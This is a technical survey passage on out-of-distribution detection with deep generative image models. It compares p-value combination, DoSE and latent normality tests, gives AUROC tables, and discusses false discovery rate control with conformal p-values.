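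A correlation near zero is weak evidence that two statistics are independent, because correlation measures only linear association. For a single point and the family $N(\theta, I_D)$ with $\theta_0 = 0$, the score statistic is $\|x\|^2$ and the typicality statistic is $\tfrac12\big|\|x\|^2 - D\big|$, so the first determines the second. Yet with $D = 3{,}072$ their correlation on clean data is only about 0.02, because the typicality statistic falls as $\|x\|^2$ increases towards $D$ and rises beyond it, and the two trends nearly cancel. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, rejects 7.0% of clean points at the 5% level and 0.7% at the 0.1% level when applied to these two statistics.

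The histogram is better evidence because it shows the distribution of $X^2$ itself. But it comes from one PixelCNN++ fitted to images of clothing, so it doesn't establish independence for Glow, the VAE or models of CIFAR-10. A histogram also shows little about the far tail, where the smallest p-values come from.

The harmonic mean depends less on independence. The probability that it falls at or below 0.05 is 5.5% for two independent p-values and 5% for two identical ones. In the Gaussian example, the probability is also 5.0%. Bergamin and colleagues nevertheless found that Fisher's method had a higher AUROC for four of their five models of clothing images, with digits as OOD data.

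In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) merge the p-values of 14 scores, mostly derived from classifiers, and add a correction because scores of the same input are often correlated. It is simpler to rank $X^2$ among its values for separate held-out clean points, since dependence between the scores then affects only the test's power.

### Combining densities instead of p-values

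Computing a p-value requires a direction in which values count as more extreme, and not every useful statistic has one. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures how common a statistic's value is among clean points. Its method, DoSE, fits a smooth density curve to the values of each statistic on the training data. The score of a new point is the sum of its log-densities under these curves, and a low sum counts as evidence that the point is OOD.

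For Glow, Morningstar and colleagues use the log-likelihood and its two terms, the log-density of the latent vector and the volume correction, as statistics. An OOD image can have an unusually high value of one term and an unusually low value of the other, so their sum looks ordinary. This happened when a Glow fitted to celebrity faces was tested on CIFAR-10. Typicality, which uses only the sum, had an AUROC of 0.634, while DoSE reached 0.861. DoSE adds the log-densities of the statistics, which treats them as independent even though the log-likelihood is exactly the sum of the other two. A variant that models them jointly with a one-class support vector machine reached 0.949.

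These results have varied between models. Morningstar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.973 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With the same three statistics, Bergamin and colleagues obtained 0.782 from their own Glow model, and Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.802 from a continuous flow.

Bergamin and colleagues object that DoSE ignores the direction of a one-sided statistic and adds another setting to choose, the smoothness of its density curves. But ignoring direction helps when the assumed direction is wrong. For the mixture of 50 normal distributions fitted to CIFAR-10, house numbers tended to have *smaller* score statistics than clean photographs. Fisher's method had an AUROC of 0.610 there, and DoSE with the same two statistics had 0.657. Typicality alone did better than both, at 0.676.

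### The 2022 results

Bergamin and colleagues tested the combination on the hierarchical VAE and on two versions each of PixelCNN++ and Glow. The table gives the single-image AUROCs from the paper's main comparison, in which DoSE combines the same two statistics as Fisher's method.

| Clean and OOD data | Model | Typicality | Score | Fisher | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | PixelCNN++ (dropout) | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
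| | PixelCNN++ (no dropout) | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| | Glow (RMSProp) | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| | Glow (Adam) | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++ (model 1) | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| | PixelCNN++ (model 2) | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| | Glow (RMSProp) | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
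| | Glow (Adam) | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |

The largest gain came from the PixelCNN++ trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Fisher's method raised its AUROC to 0.937, from 0.831 for typicality alone and 0.882 for the score statistic alone. The largest loss came from the Glow trained with RMSProp, where combining lowered the AUROC from 0.911 for the score statistic alone to 0.860. Typicality performed at chance for this model, so its p-values for digits carried little information, and multiplying by them mostly added noise. For example, a digit with a score p-value of 0.01 and a typicality p-value of 0.90 gets a combined p-value of 0.051.

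With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data for CIFAR-10, Fisher's method had a higher AUROC than either single statistic for all five models. But both single statistics were close to chance, and the combined test was still close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.554 and 0.588.

Across all fifteen cases, Fisher's method beat the better single statistic eleven times and the worse one every time. An analyst without OOD data can't know which statistic will be better, so the combination is mainly useful for avoiding the worse choice. It can still do worse than the better statistic when the other is misleading. Under both Glow models and the VAE fitted to CIFAR-10, typicality ranked CelebA faces shrunk by bilinear interpolation as less suspicious than CIFAR-10 photographs. For the Glow trained with Adam, the score statistic alone had an AUROC of 0.585, but the combination had 0.482.

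Testing images in pairs made combining the statistics more useful for detecting house numbers. For the second PixelCNN++ fitted to CIFAR-10, Fisher's method reached an AUROC of 0.823 on pairs, compared with 0.772 for the better single statistic.

The results for the hierarchical VAE on clothing need some caution because the paper's tables disagree. The main comparison gives an AUROC of 0.488 for typicality and 0.938 for Fisher's method, but two appendix tables give 0.834 and 0.971. The plain log-likelihood also differs (0.262 versus 0.065), which suggests that the figures come from different training runs. When Bergamin and colleagues trained five such models, the averages were 0.506 for typicality and 0.922 for Fisher's method, close to the main comparison.

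### A combined test on latent vectors

Bomatter and colleagues combine two statistics, neither of which uses the likelihood, to check whether the 3,072 latent values that a continuous flow assigns to an image look like independent draws from $N(0,1)$.

The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the numbers have the right distribution. It sorts them as $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$ and computes

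$$A^2 = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A wrong mean, spread or shape raises $A^2$, and the logarithms give extra weight to misfit in the tails.

The other statistic detects correlations between coordinates. A Fourier transform gives the power at each frequency in the sequence of latent numbers, and the statistic is the standard deviation of these powers divided by their mean. For independent normal noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio is about 1. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and raises the ratio. Doubling every latent number leaves the ratio unchanged, so this statistic cannot detect errors of scale, which $A^2$ detects.

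The test keeps the larger of the two statistics' quantiles and recalibrates it on a separate half of the calibration set. Taking the larger quantile is equivalent to taking the smaller p-value, as Tippett's method does, but with recalibration the test doesn't have to assume the two statistics are independent.

This precaution matters for some pairs of statistics. On clean images, Tippett's formula was only slightly too conservative for the two statistics above. It was far too conservative when Bomatter and colleagues paired Anderson–Darling with Kolmogorov–Smirnov, another test of normality that detects much the same departures. Recalibration worked well in both cases.

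The AUROCs below are for single images, with all methods applied to the same flow. DoSE uses Morningstar and colleagues' three statistics here.

| Fitted to | Tested against | Typicality | DoSE | Latent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
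| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The latent test is clearly better for most dataset pairs, but its AUROC of 0.671 for faces against CIFAR-10 photographs means that it ranks an image from each set in the wrong order about a third of the time. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. It detected JPEG compression especially well, at 0.97, but did worse than both alternatives on altered contrast, at 0.60. When Bomatter and colleagues instead combined the statistics by adding log-densities, as in DoSE, the AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.915 for house numbers and from 0.671 to 0.615 for faces.

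The bound that Bomatter and colleagues prove for the false-alarm rate has an explicit formula. For $n$ calibration images split into equal halves, the rate is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{4\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)} + \sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $n = 5{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is $0.05 + 0.118 + 0.027$, or about 20%. A guarantee of 6% would need about a million calibration images.

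The actual calibration is much better than the bound guarantees. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured false-alarm rates closely followed the nominal ones. The bound is loose because it covers the largest possible error at any threshold and because it includes errors in the first half's quantiles, even though the second half corrects them.

### False discoveries

Bergamin and colleagues also consider an analyst who wants to remove outliers from a large dataset. Testing each point at the 5% level would discard about 350 out of 7,000 clean images. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many outliers the test also removes. In a dataset of 1,000 clean and 10 OOD images, a 5% test flags about 50 clean images. Even if it also flags all 10 OOD images, about 83% of the flagged images are clean.

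The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of clean points among the flagged points, with the share counted as zero if the test flags nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps this rate below a chosen $\alpha$:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, as $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$.
3. Reject the null for the $k$ points with the smallest p-values.

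With ten points and $\alpha = 0.10$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.022, 0.027 and 0.20, and the others are larger still, the procedure rejects three points. The second p-value, 0.022, exceeds its limit of 0.02, but the procedure still rejects that point because the third p-value, 0.027, is below its limit of 0.03.

The limits follow from the expected number of false rejections. If all $m$ points were clean, about $mt$ of them would have p-values below a cutoff $t$. At the cutoff $k\alpha/m$, this is about $k\alpha$ points, or a share $\alpha$ of the $k$ rejections.

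The 2022 paper treats the false discovery rate as if it were the share of clean points that the procedure flags. In a poster on the same work, Bergamin and colleagues describe the procedure as controlling "the percentage of in-distribution data classified as outliers". That percentage stays below $\alpha$ on average if the p-values are valid, because the procedure never flags a point whose p-value is above $\alpha$. But testing every point at level $\alpha$ without correction has the same property. The paper's plots show that the share of clean images flagged stays below $\alpha$, so they don't show that the correction controls false discoveries.

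The two quantities can differ greatly, as in the CIFAR-10 run where the procedure rejected only five images at levels below 0.2, all of them clean. Those five were less than 0.1% of the 7,000 clean images but 100% of the discoveries. A single run can't refute a guarantee about an average. However, p-values of exactly zero probably caused these rejections, and if so, similar false rejections would occur in most runs.

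### How calibration size limits the procedure

Using the correct rank formula would remove the zeros but make it harder to reject anything. With $N = 3{,}000$ calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,001. Suppose the analyst tests 17,000 images, such as 7,000 clean images and 10,000 OOD ones, at $\alpha = 0.05$. For $k$ images to be rejected at the smallest p-value, the procedure requires

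$$\frac{1}{3{,}001} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{17{,}000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge 113.3 .$$

The procedure rejects nothing at this p-value unless at least 114 images exceed every calibration value. If all 17,000 images were clean, between five and six would do so by chance on average, and 114 is the smallest number of images for which that is less than 5%.

Even a perfect statistic can fail this requirement. *Beyond Validity* (2026) examines the case where every OOD point has a more extreme value than any clean point. All OOD points then get the p-value $1/(N+1)$. With exact p-values, the procedure would find them all. If 100 of the 17,000 images are OOD, about six clean ones will typically share the smallest p-value, and the total of about 106 is still too few. The paper also notes that clean points can sometimes make up the shortfall. With 110 OOD images, four clean ones would be enough.

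The share of tested points that must reach the smallest p-value is $1/(\alpha(N+1))$, or about 0.67% in this example. Testing fewer images at a time doesn't change this share, but a larger calibration set lowers it. To be sure of finding 10 perfectly separated OOD images among 17,000, the analyst would need 33,999 calibration images.

Fisher's method can give p-values below the limit, but only by assuming that the statistics are independent. If both statistics give an image a p-value of 1/3,001, the combined p-value is about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, small enough to reject that image alone. 3,000 images are too few to measure how often clean data produce such a value. For the two dependent statistics in the Gaussian example, clean points would reach a combined p-value this small about 125 times too often. Recalibrating the combined statistic on held-out images removes the error but brings back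 the limit.

### A shared calibration set

All the rank p-values in such a screening use the same calibration set, so they are dependent. If the calibration values happen to be low, every test point looks more unusual than it should. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the calibration set as determining a step function that maps every test point's statistic to a p-value.

Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this dependence. The p-values are positively dependent in a way that the procedure allows, and the false discovery rate is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of clean points among those tested. They report that *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) shows the rate is almost exactly $\pi_0\alpha$ for the same procedure. With 7,000 clean images among 17,000, a nominal level of 5% therefore gives a false discovery rate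 of about 2.1%.

An analyst can recover this slack with Storey's correction, which estimates $\pi_0$ from the number of large p-values. For a cutoff $\lambda$, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_i > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)},$$

and the procedure then runs at level $\alpha/\hat\pi_0$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, about 3,500 clean images have larger p-values. If no OOD image does, $\hat\pi_0$ is 0.41 and the level rises to 0.12. The number of images that must reach the smallest p-value then falls from 114 to 47. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate stays below $\alpha$ with this correction too.

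Fisher's method is less robust when an analyst uses it across points, to test whether a whole collection is clean. The correlation between the p-values of two clean points, after any transformation, is only $1/(N+2)$, but it adds up over many points. If the number of test points is $\gamma$ times the number of calibration points, and both are large, the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test approaches

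$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right).$$

With 9,000 test points and 3,000 calibration points, the false-positive rate averages 20.5%, and for one calibration set in ten it is above about 72%. With only ten test points, the excess over the nominal rate is negligible. Bates and colleagues give a corrected threshold for large collections of test points.

The guarantee for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is also an average over calibration sets, so the false discovery rate can be higher for an unlucky set. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues protect against this because they are valid for most calibration sets and independent of one another once the set is fixed. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the share of false discoveries simultaneously for many possible lists, so an analyst can look at the results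 before choosing one.

The adjustment raises the number of discoveries the procedure needs. With 1,000 calibration points and $\alpha = 0.05$, ordinary rank p-values require 2% of the tested points to reach the smallest possible value. Adjusting for 90% confidence raises that value to 0.0046 and the required share to about 9%.
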